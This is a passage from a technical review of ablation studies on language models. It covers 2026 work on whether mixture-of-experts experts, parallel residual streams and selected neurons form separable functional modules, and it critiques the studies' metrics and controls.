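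Testing whether a function also exists outside its module requires removing the module and trying hard to recover the function. A new decoder can show whether the information is still there, and relearning speed can show whether the network kept most of the mechanism. Neither test is enough alone, because a decoder can find information that the network never uses, and slow relearning may come from general damage to the model. Shilov and colleagues checked for general damage by comparing their model with filtered models that had less training but the same general loss. In the later stages of retraining, their model recovered at the same rate as one of the filtered models. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out that if a module is too small to hold the knowledge, the network will have to store some of it elsewhere.

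Roles that nobody assigned are the hardest to rule out because there is no list of them. An experimenter can record which unlabelled inputs strongly activate a module and then ablate it on those inputs. For the California module, these tests would include inputs about Oregon and Texas. The experimenter can also repeat the training with the labels exchanged between modules. If the social expert's position in the network gives it an additional role, such as handling tokens that the router cannot match to an expert, that role should stay with the position when the label moves. A third test is to use an intervention that was not part of training. For example, if the model was only trained to work with a module removed, the experimenter can patch the module's activity instead.

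## Streams and experts built for performance

Most separate channels in large language models have no assigned role. Engineers divide layers into experts to save computation, and some also run several residual streams in parallel because this helps deep networks train. If these channels specialised without being trained to, ablating one would remove a particular ability. In 2026 several groups tested how much they specialise, and most found much less specialisation than token routing suggests.

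### Six expert families in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues fixed their hypotheses about Command A+ before they ablated anything. The model has 218 billion parameters, and in each layer a router picks 8 of the 128 experts for each token, plus one shared expert that is always on. They ran labelled text through the model and recorded the router's choices. For each of six categories (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they picked the 16 experts with the highest lift, which is roughly how much more often the router uses an expert on that kind of text than on text in general. They registered these families in advance so that they couldn't later choose whichever groups gave clean results.

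They then blocked one family at a time and applied the two requirements described earlier: the comparison with random experts and the one-third limit on off-target effects. All figures below are increases in loss, in nats.

| Family | Own category | Threshold from random experts | One-third limit | Worst off-target effect | Registered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 (English) | pass |
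| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass, by 0.002 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 (English) | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 (general) | pass |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail, by 0.009 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable | not applicable | fail |

Arabic passes comfortably, with an off-target effect of 0.43 against a limit of 0.60. Spanish also passes, but by far less than the measurement uncertainty. Salomone and colleagues therefore added a stricter rule, based on 95% confidence intervals, that requires the upper end of the off-target effect to be below a third of the lower end of the intended effect. Only Arabic passes this rule. Spanish fails because the lower end of its intended effect is 1.23, which reduces the limit to 0.41, and even the central estimate of the harm to Arabic is above that. Mathematics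 fails because its off-target effect of 0.08 was not measured precisely enough.

The results also depended on how the researchers measured damage. They used four metrics: accuracy on tasks, the likelihood of the text of a problem, the likelihood of its correct solution, and the likelihood of ordinary text in each language. Spanish looked like a clean module on one set of passages but a borderline case on Wikipedia articles. Mathematics looked selective when they measured the likelihood of solutions, but blocking the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on a general test. Blocking the code experts did not change accuracy on a programming test but raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats. The accuracy tests were small, though. The mathematics test had 25 questions, so the 16-point drop amounts to four questions.

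Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share machinery. This explains the failure of the three skills better than it explains the results for the languages, because Chinese also has its own script and vocabulary, and its family missed the limit by a wide margin. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say what makes Arabic special because only one module survived.

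The way they defined a family may also have obscured some real modules. They identify the two experts that the Spanish and Arabic families share only by number (30 and 86) and block a family's experts in every layer, which suggests that each family is one set of 16 expert numbers applied to all 32 layers. Experts are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so expert 30 in one layer need not be related to expert 30 in the next. If the families are defined this way, choosing 16 experts separately in each layer might give more selective results.

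As a positive control, the researchers applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and for tasks. They measured the overlap between two sets of experts as the number they share divided by the number in at least one of them. The language sets overlapped by 0.60 with each other and by 0.19 with the task sets. In Command A+ the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so its routing separates the categories much less. This comparison covers only which experts the router selects, so it shows that the method can detect separate routing, but not whether the ablation test would have confirmed modules in Qwen3. The researchers also did not test a negative control, a model known to have no modules.

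The main tests used a version of Command A+ compressed to 4-bit weights, and the rounding might have blurred the experts' roles. That explanation can be ruled out, because at full precision Arabic was again the only language or skill to pass, with an effect of 1.81 nats. Spanish moved to just below the threshold on the registered rule. The results are still limited to one model and about ten random draws for each threshold. The selectivity rule also compares languages only with languages and skills only with skills, so blocking the Arabic experts could have harmed the model's coding without affecting the verdict.

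### Whether routing statistics predict ablation effects

Running ablations takes a lot of compute, so engineers who want to shrink a model usually use routing statistics to decide which experts to delete. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics identify the experts that matter. They used three smaller models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the average weight it gives the expert when selected, the average size of the expert's activity, and how much that activity varies.

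At each of 200 token positions, the study ranked the active experts by a statistic. It zeroed the output of the highest-ranked expert, measured the change in loss, and then did the same for the lowest-ranked. If the statistic were useful, zeroing the highest-ranked expert would reliably produce the larger change. The study tested four statistics at five layers in three models. None of the 60 combinations met its criterion, which required two significance tests to agree after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest effect was a Cohen's $d$ of 0.22.

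The statistics may well be weakly related to how much an expert matters, but they are of almost no use for predicting what one ablation will do. Engmann and colleagues describe the direction of the effects as inconsistent, but 44 of the 60 are positive. For the average size of an expert's activity, 14 of 15 are positive, with a mean $d$ of about 0.065. If the differences followed a bell curve, the higher-ranked expert would matter more at about 53% of positions.

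Their argument that the tests were sensitive enough is also weaker than it looks. As a control, they ranked experts by the weight the router gave them for the particular token. In the last layer of OLMoE, this produced a $d$ of 0.231, which they count as a real effect even though it passed only one of the two significance tests at the corrected threshold (the other gave $p = 0.019$, against a threshold of 0.01). They dismissed an almost equal effect of 0.222 in Qwen1.5-MoE because the two tests disagreed in the same way.

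A second experiment helps explain why the choice of expert mattered so little. Engmann and colleagues removed between one and seven of the eight active experts at one layer of OLMoE at a time, starting with those the router weighted most heavily. The table shows the average rise in loss, in nats.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
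| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, so any rule for choosing experts would have looked nearly harmless there. The last layer was much more sensitive. Self-repair would produce this pattern, because no later layer can compensate for damage to the last one. But the experts' outputs were also about 41 times larger in the last layer than in the first, which could also explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

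A few tokens were also affected far more than the averages suggest. With seven experts removed from the last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats, but for the worst-affected 5% of tokens it was at least 2.6 nats, which cut the probability of the right token to at most about a fourteenth of its former value. An expert could therefore be essential in rare cases and still look dispensable on average.

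Removing most of the selected experts from every layer at once can severely reduce a model's performance. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports that nine models kept 98.8% of their performance on average when they used only the top two-thirds of the experts their routers had selected. But Qwen3-30B-A3B kept only 13.5% of its performance on mathematics and code when it used two experts per token instead of eight. Small losses in each layer may add up, or later layers may no longer be able to compensate for losses in earlier ones.

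The amount of redundancy also depends on training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measured how much the loss rose when one expert's output was set to zero. The rise was larger in models that had seen the same training data more often, and smaller in models trained with dropout. Experts can therefore appear dispensable in one model but not in another with the same architecture.

Similarity between experts' outputs is also a poor guide to whether the experts duplicate one another. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) found that the outputs of experts in six models occupied heavily overlapping sets of directions. Even so, adding further experts while holding the routing fixed improved prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

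### Experts that images use and vision does not need

The clearest case of models routing tokens to experts they don't depend on comes from models that read both images and text. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4 in *Lit Up but Not Needed*. They called an expert vision-exclusive if image tokens used it more than ten times as heavily as text tokens did, and more heavily than they would if the router spread image tokens evenly across experts. Qwen3-VL has 727 such experts among 6,144, and they receive about a quarter of all the routing from image tokens, so they look like a vision module when judged by routing alone.

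Blocking all 727 vision-exclusive experts lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across tests of visual perception, while blocking random sets of the same size lowered it by 2.4 points on the five main tests. The vision-exclusive experts received the informative parts of images and produced outputs of ordinary size, but the model worked almost as well with other experts, or none, in their place.

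Ge and colleagues then used "scoped lesions", which remove experts only at certain token positions. A vision-language model uses the same layers for the image, the question and the answer, so an ordinary ablation damages the processing of all three. In Qwen3-VL, 424 of the experts that image tokens used most were also used regularly for text. Removing these experts everywhere lowered the score by 31.5 points, compared with 1.0 point when they were removed only at image positions and 30.0 when they were removed only at text positions. Nearly all the damage therefore came from disrupting the processing of the question and answer, though researchers using only an ordinary ablation would have attributed it to vision. Removing the experts everywhere also lowered accuracy on a text-only test by 22 points.

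Silencing every routed expert at every image position lowered Qwen3-VL's score by only 3 points, although it made the model worse at reading text inside images. Gemma-4 lost 25.5 points in the same test, so the experts that process images matter in some models. Gemma-4's vision-exclusive experts were still dispensable.

Ge and colleagues trace the apparent specialisation to load balancing, which is any method that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally. An image produces far more tokens than the question about it, so the router can satisfy this pressure by spreading image tokens over experts that text rarely needs. Kimi-VL balances its load by adding a learned number to each expert's score. When the researchers removed these numbers, the count of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, and accuracy stayed within the noise. A feature introduced for efficiency had created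 most of what looked like a module. (Trainers can also push routing towards real modules. *EMO* (2026), for example, restricts all the tokens of a document to one pool of experts during training.)

### Single experts with measurable roles

Other work did find individual experts with specific effects. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built small language models of 76 to 84 million parameters with 1,024 very small experts in each of eight layers. The router gives each token a position in a 64-dimensional space, in which every expert also has a position, and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. The selected experts add

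$$\Delta h = \sum_i w_i\, W_{\text{up},i}\, \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{down},i}\, h)$$

to the token's representation $h$. The product $W_{\text{down},i}\,h$ is a single number, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, $W_{\text{up},i}$ is the direction in which the expert writes, and $w_i$ is the router's weight. Each expert therefore reads one number and writes along one direction, much like a single neuron in an ordinary feed-forward block.

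Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled each expert by the words whose probability its output raises most. These include "before", "after" and "prior" for one expert in the last layer, and the names of European capitals for another in the sixth. They judged about 15% of the experts to have one clear meaning and 65% to be moderately mixed. These figures show that an expert can write along a single direction without that direction having a single meaning, although Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts monosemantic by construction.

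Removing one expert could change the output considerably. With the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", deleting the most heavily weighted expert in one layer reduced the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of time-related words by 33.7% on suitable prompts, and blocking one associated with geography lowered the probability of geographical words by 23.2%. The effect was close to zero for the other two categories tested, numbers and discourse connectives such as "moreover".

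Blocking random experts had no effect, but this control is weak evidence that the first two results are specific to the target experts. The model uses at most about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a randomly chosen expert is almost always idle, and blocking it changes nothing. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain the two categories that failed in the same way, saying that the router rarely selected the target expert on the test prompts. A better comparison would block another expert that was active on the same prompt and had a similar weight.

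The influence of these experts probably doesn't come from the router's geometry. In a version of the model with an ordinary linear router, pushing tokens towards a geographical expert still raised the probability of geographical words by up to 293%. The advantage of geometric routing is that a researcher can read an expert's speciality from its position instead of running many prompts to find it.

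These results are compatible with those of Engmann and colleagues. Ternovtsii and Bilak picked prompts on which a particular expert should matter, whereas Engmann and colleagues averaged over ordinary text, where such cases would be rare. The experts in the two studies also differ greatly in size. In a standard model, one expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and Zhou and colleagues found that neurons serving different domains are mixed together within experts. They also found that during pretraining the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing while the ranking of experts stayed comparatively stable, so an expert's importance can hold steady while the importance of its neurons changes. Shrinking an expert to one neuron removes this problem, although Ternovtsii and Bilak have not shown that their findings extend to larger models.

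An expert can also push the output in some direction without the model depending on it. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) took Qwen3-30B-A3B while it was writing code and raised the router's scores for the experts that usually process the colon in clock times. Digits rose from 9% of the output to 79%, compared with 2% when they promoted random experts. Promoting experts associated with religion made religious words several times more likely, though rarely likely enough to appear in the text. But when they removed one religion expert that the model had selected by itself, the probability of religious words fell by only 0.26 percentage points more than after removing a comparable expert, and the confidence interval included zero. Promotion had given the target experts a weight of about 0.96, more than twice the normal 0.42 for a top-ranked expert.

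### Several residual streams in place of one

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, introduced them to ease a trade-off in deep networks. Some ways of arranging the residual stream let the training signal fade before it reaches the early layers, and others make the representations in successive layers too similar. With $n$ streams stacked as the rows of a table $X_l$, each attention or feed-forward block $F$ updates them by

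$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}} X_l + (H^{\text{post}})^\top F(H^{\text{pre}} X_l).$$

The read weights $H^{\text{pre}}$ combine the streams into one input for the block, the write weights $H^{\text{post}}$ set how much of its output each stream receives, and the mixer $H^{\text{res}}$ moves content between streams.

Suppose two streams hold the numbers 3 and 1, and the block reads half of each, so its input is 2. If it outputs 4 and the write weights are 1 and 0.5, the block contributes 4 to the first stream and 2 to the second. The mixer keeps 90% of each stream and exchanges 10%, which turns the original values of 3 and 1 into 2.8 and 1.2. Adding the block's contributions gives new values of 6.8 and 3.2.

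Multiplying many unrestricted mixers together can make signals grow or shrink uncontrollably in a deep network. *mHC* (2025), short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, prevents this by requiring every mixer to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to 1. The mixer in the example meets these requirements, so mixing leaves the total at 4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of large open-weight models that use these connections.

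These streams are only weakly separated. Every block can read from and write to all of them, so removing one stream changes a block's input, and the block may respond to that change. Each block also writes the same output to every stream, differing only in strength. The design has neither the protection against self-repair that sealed channels would give nor any pressure for the streams to hold different information.

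### Removing two streams and restoring one

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with 36 layers and four such streams, and tested whether the streams could replace one another. They borrowed the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then check whether reintroducing it, or a substitute, restores the lost function. At a chosen layer they set two streams to zero, then put back the saved activity of one. They measured the damage as the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions $p$ and the damaged model's predictions $q$,

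$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. The recovery from restoring stream $i$ while stream $j$ stays at zero is

$$R(+i,-j) = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(+i,-j)}{\text{KL}(-i,-j)}.$$

If removing both streams gives a divergence of 2 and restoring one brings it down to 0.5, the recovery is 75%.

Restoring stream $i$ after both streams are ablated produces the same state as ablating only stream $j$, because stream $i$ has its original activity, stream $j$ is at zero, and the researchers held the mixers fixed throughout. The rescue therefore only compares the damage from losing one stream with the damage from losing both, whereas the genetic experiment can test a substitute.

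The table gives the average recoveries over layers, in per cent.

| Pair of streams | First restored | Second restored | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4 | 58.7 | 143.1 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 155.4 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1 | 66.5 | 137.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5 | 81.1 | 139.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6 | 82.4 | 149.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8 | 71.5 | 144.3 |

All six sums are above 100%. Peng and colleagues interpret the high recoveries for streams 0 and 2 as functional redundancy, since either stream can restore most of what the model lost. Sums above 100% would imply redundancy if damage were additive, because the recoveries of two independent contributions would then sum to 100%, but KL divergence isn't additive in this way.

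The divergence is at its minimum of zero when the model is intact, so for small disturbances it grows with the square of their size. Suppose two streams make equal contributions that add together and shift the predictions in the same direction. If losing one stream causes a divergence of 1 unit, losing both doubles the disturbance and causes a divergence of 4. Restoring either stream brings the divergence from 4 to 1, a recovery of 75%. The two recoveries sum to 150%, even though neither stream duplicates the other and the model needs both to produce its normal output.

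More generally, let $u$ and $v$ be the changes in the logits from losing each stream. For small changes,

$$\text{KL}(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} u^\top C u,$$

where $C$ is a matrix that depends on the intact model's predictions. If the changes add, the two recoveries sum to

$$1 + \frac{2\,u^\top C v}{(u+v)^\top C (u+v)}.$$

The sum exceeds 100% whenever $u^\top C v$ is positive, meaning the two contributions point in broadly the same direction. It reaches its maximum of 150% when they are identical.

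| Relationship between the streams | Recoveries | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, unrelated directions, equal strength | 50% and 50% | 100% |
| Additive, same direction, one twice as strong | 89% and 56% | 144% |
| Additive, same direction, equal strength | 75% and 75% | 150% |
| Either stream is enough alone | 100% and 100% | 200% |

The second case is close to the result for streams 0 and 1, which had recoveries of 84.4% and 58.7%. The design also makes similar directions likely, because every block writes the same output to all the streams.

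Streams 0 and 2 are slightly above the 150% maximum, but this may not reflect real redundancy, because the approximation holds only for small disturbances and removing two streams sometimes caused a divergence of about 3 nats. Suppose the intact model gives the right one of two words a probability of 99%, and two streams each supply half of its lead in logits. Losing one stream reduces the probability to 91% and gives a divergence of 0.063. Losing both reduces it to 50% and gives 0.637. Each stream's recovery is then 90%, and the sum is 180% even though the contributions are perfectly additive. In other cases, a large disturbance can push the sum down towards 100%. The recoveries alone therefore can't establish redundancy or rule it out.

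It would be more informative to calculate Gong and colleagues' interaction term from the correct token's logit. The term would be near zero for additive streams and large for streams that compensate for each other. The final normalisation can still create some interaction, so it would help to hold it fixed when measuring the logits. Replacing the streams with activity from other text, instead of zeros, would reduce the risk of spoofing.

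The evidence for an asymmetry between streams is stronger. In the pair of streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovered 15.9 percentage points more than restoring stream 1, so ablating stream 3 alone did more damage than ablating stream 1 alone. This conclusion doesn't depend on how KL divergence grows. It shows that some streams matter more than others, but not what they do, because Peng and colleagues measured the predictions as a whole rather than separate abilities. Their model was also trained on only about 3.2 billion tokens of text. It answered just 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, too few to test whether any stream specialised in facts.

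### One dominant stream, or several in turn

The streams in a hyper-connected model usually begin as identical copies with no distinct roles. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that in small models with four streams, one stream soon supplied most of what the blocks read and received most of what they wrote. That stream also contained most of the interpretable features the researchers could identify. They suggest a feedback loop in which a stream with a small early advantage grows larger, contributes more to later blocks, and so receives more from them. Ablating the dominant stream in such a model would be much like ablating the whole residual stream, while ablating any other would have little effect.

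Alimaskina and colleagues reduced this collapse by multiplying each copy by its own learned scale, which made the streams slightly different before the first block. They found that the streams became more even in size and the models predicted text slightly better, but they did not test whether the more balanced streams had distinct functions.

A much larger model uses its streams differently. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and four streams. A typical block relied on about two streams, but the dominant stream changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 supplied most of the input in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 supplied most of it in the second half. No stream was the least used everywhere, so there was no obvious candidate to delete.

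Zhao and colleagues tested the weaker connections by keeping only the strongest read or write weights for each token and scaling them up to preserve the total. Keeping three of the four raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) by at most 2.7%. Keeping two raised it by 12 to 14%, and with only two write weights the score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, while the score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. This difference doesn't locate mathematics in any particular stream, because the intervention changed every layer and errors can build up over a long calculation but not in a one-step answer.

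How well the mixers kept the streams separate also depended on depth. In layers 22 to 42 they left each stream almost unchanged, and replacing them with mixers that made no change at all raised perplexity by only 1.9%. The same replacement in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. The streams therefore exchange little directly in the later layers, but they can still affect one another indirectly because each block reads a blend of them.

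Streams can develop different contents when training gives them different objectives. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) trained models to search documents in two ways, by matching words and by matching meaning. At the output, the two objectives either shared the average of all the streams or each used its own half of them. The streams remained very similar throughout the network when the objectives shared the average, but when each objective had its own half, the two halves diverged, though only in the final layers, and search results improved slightly.

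The improvement remained when Agarwal and colleagues prevented the mixers from moving anything between streams, so it came from what the blocks read and wrote. They did not ablate the streams, but their measurements suggest that removing half of the streams just before the output should mainly harm the objective that half serves, and that removing the same half in an early layer should harm both objectives, because both still use all the streams there.

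## Selective ablation in models with no built-in modules

Most language models have no separate streams, experts or assigned modules, but ablation can be selective in them if the experimenter picks the right neurons. If that is generally true, designing separation into a model may not be worth the loss in performance.

The observation is older than large language models. Han and colleagues cite two earlier cases of specialisation that no one designed. Yang and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks developed groups of neurons, each active during one task (*Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, 2019). Dobs and colleagues found that image networks trained on both faces and objects split into a subnetwork for each (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, 2022).

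### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues looked for similar divisions in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains that each depend on a different network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They acknowledge that their assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis, because many of the tasks have not been tested against brain recordings.

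Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". To find the neurons that matter, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching for every neuron at once. The score of neuron $i$ is

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i,$$

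where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each prompt and $\nabla_i$ is the rate at which the right answer's lead over the wrong one changes with that activity. A neuron with an activity of 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and a gradient of 0.2, scores 0.4. A neuron that detects the difference between the prompts but has no influence on the answer scores zero.

For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They calculated the overlap between two tasks' neurons as Salomone and colleagues did for experts. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

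Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons selected for one task also mattered for another, which gave $46 \times 45 = 2{,}070$ pairs of tasks. While the model did the second task, they replaced the selected neurons' activity with the activity those neurons had on that task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 across domains, as mentioned earlier. Because they never tested neurons on the task used to select them, the selection procedure alone cannot explain the difference.

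The table breaks the results down by the domain of the ablated neurons. The last two columns come from a check on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, in which Han and colleagues used mean ablation instead. All figures are percentage-point drops in accuracy.

| Domain | Tasks | Same domain, swapped | Other domains, swapped | Same domain, mean | Other domains, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
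| Formal | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the average drop of 25.9 points. It supplies $20 \times 19 = 380$ of the 580 same-domain pairs, and some of its tasks are near-duplicates, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words. Giving each domain equal weight reduces the average drop to 19.1 points. Social reasoning has the weakest result, and the difference between its same-domain and cross-domain effects was not statistically significant.

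### How much depends on the type of ablation

Unlike mean ablation, swapping in activity from the alternative prompt inserts evidence for the wrong answer, and it did far more damage. Averaged equally over the four domains, the same-domain drop in accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B was 18.3 points with swapping, 4.5 with mean ablation and 5.0 with zero ablation. The model therefore kept most of its accuracy without the information in these neurons, presumably because other neurons carried enough of it.

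Mean ablation is also a better test than swapping of whether language neurons matter outside language. Two physical-reasoning prompts may differ in whether an object is a rubber duck or an iron chain but have much the same grammar. Neurons that handle grammar should have similar activity on both, so swapping their values changes little even if the model needs those neurons. Mean and zero ablation avoid this problem, and the drop in other domains was still only 0.6 and 0.7 points. Language remains separate from reasoning in these tests, although the ratio between the two effects falls from 44 in the main results to about 10.

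The number of neurons matters as well. In Qwen2.5-32B, widening the selection made the swaps more damaging but less selective.

| Neurons selected | Same-domain drop | Cross-domain drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Larger ablation effects are therefore less selective. Han and colleagues had to zero 5% of neurons to visibly change the model's writing. On a question about a rubber band left in a hot car, removing language neurons produced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, and removing physical-reasoning neurons did the opposite. This result is striking, but it comes from a single question.

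Han and colleagues compared their ablations with ablations of neurons from other domains, not of random neurons. This comparison is stricter in one respect, because neurons from other domains also strongly affect the model's answers on some task, whereas ablating most random neurons would have almost no effect. A random control would still help to show whether the small cross-domain effects come from mechanisms the domains share or from the general disruption of disturbing a couple of thousand neurons.

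### Whether the domains reflect meaning or computation

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials, so the neurons might group by topic even if the model used the same kind of reasoning for both.

To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the 46 tasks automatically, first by shared neurons and then by four measures of how similar the prompts were in wording or meaning. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the four domains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. The best of the other groupings, which used a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39. In a second analysis, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than their similarity in meaning would predict. This domain effect was much smaller after controlling for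 the meaning of whole sentences (a coefficient of 0.14) than after controlling for any of the three simpler measures (0.38 to 0.47), so meaning probably explains a good part of the overlap.

These controls compare only the prompts. Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last position before the answer, where some neurons may simply promote a type of answer, such as numbers for arithmetic. Comparing tasks from different domains that have the same possible answers would test whether they do.

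Han and colleagues also ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but barely separated the three reasoning domains from each other. They conclude that the finer divisions appear only in models that can solve the tasks. This is plausible, but GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models. It also usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so attribution patching had little to detect. Earlier training checkpoints of one of the large models would make a closer comparison.

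*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found a less clear division within language. It compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for grammatical tasks overlapped little with those for tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts, but they also overlapped little with one another. However, circuits performed other tasks of the same kind better than tasks of the other kind, so related tasks may share mechanisms that counting shared parts does not detect.

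### Why selected neurons can be more specific than modules

Suppose ten layers each contain five neurons for arithmetic and five for grammar. Removing a layer would harm both abilities equally, while removing the 50 arithmetic neurons would harm only arithmetic. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but that each domain had mostly different neurons. Ablating whole architectural units, such as layers, would miss this division, much as ablating a whole expert removes neurons that serve different subjects.

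The size of a circuit also depends on where in a layer the experimenter looks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the parts that make a verb agree with its subject. Circuits made of individual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the output values of feed-forward blocks. Each output value is a weighted sum over all the neurons in its block, so it mixes signals that were separate in the neurons. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost fully, and ablating them almost eliminated it.

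However, attribution can give a dormant backup component a score of zero, as can other measurements of single components in an intact model. For example, it would score both inputs of the toy function $d = a + b - ab$ as zero when $a = b = 1$. Attribution can therefore miss the redundant components that make ablation hard to interpret.

Rankings of neurons are also less reliable further down. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), two ways of calculating attribution agreed on 42 of the 50 most important neurons but on only 356 of the top 1,024. Han and colleagues' selections contain more than 1,024 neurons, so a different attribution method might produce rather different lists, even if the pattern across domains remained.

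### Finding groups without choosing the tasks first

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) started from ten million ordinary prompts, rather than from human categories as Han and colleagues did, and looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly had high attribution together. It then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed only if zeroing it changed the prediction substantially, and keeping it while zeroing nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged.

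One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Zeroing these six changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When the test kept only these six and four neurons that are active on most text, and removed about 86,000 others, the divergence was 0.053.

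Such groups explain only part of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues found a group that passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, and in at least twelve layers at once for 3.3%. In a smaller run, they found a group that passed in at least one layer for 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% after they shuffled neurons between groups. Most of the groups they classified handled common phrases or suppressed particular words, and under 4% were involved in retrieving facts or calculating. The method examines only the last position in each prompt, so it misses groups that work across several words. The rest of the model's behaviour may or may not divide into such groups.

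### What a list of neurons leaves unexplained

Finding a selective set of neurons shows where an ability is vulnerable, but not how the neurons produce the answer or whether each one is needed. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six "an" neurons, with the other neurons in those layers removed. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect. One neuron preserved most of the ability when kept alone, but the others could make up for its loss. A group that copies names from earlier in the text passes the same tests, but removing one particular neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

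*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines 28 neurons in one layer of the same Llama model. The model uses these neurons both for ordinary sums and for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" An ablation could show that the two tasks share neurons, but that result wouldn't show how the model answers the month question. It might count around a cycle of twelve months, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

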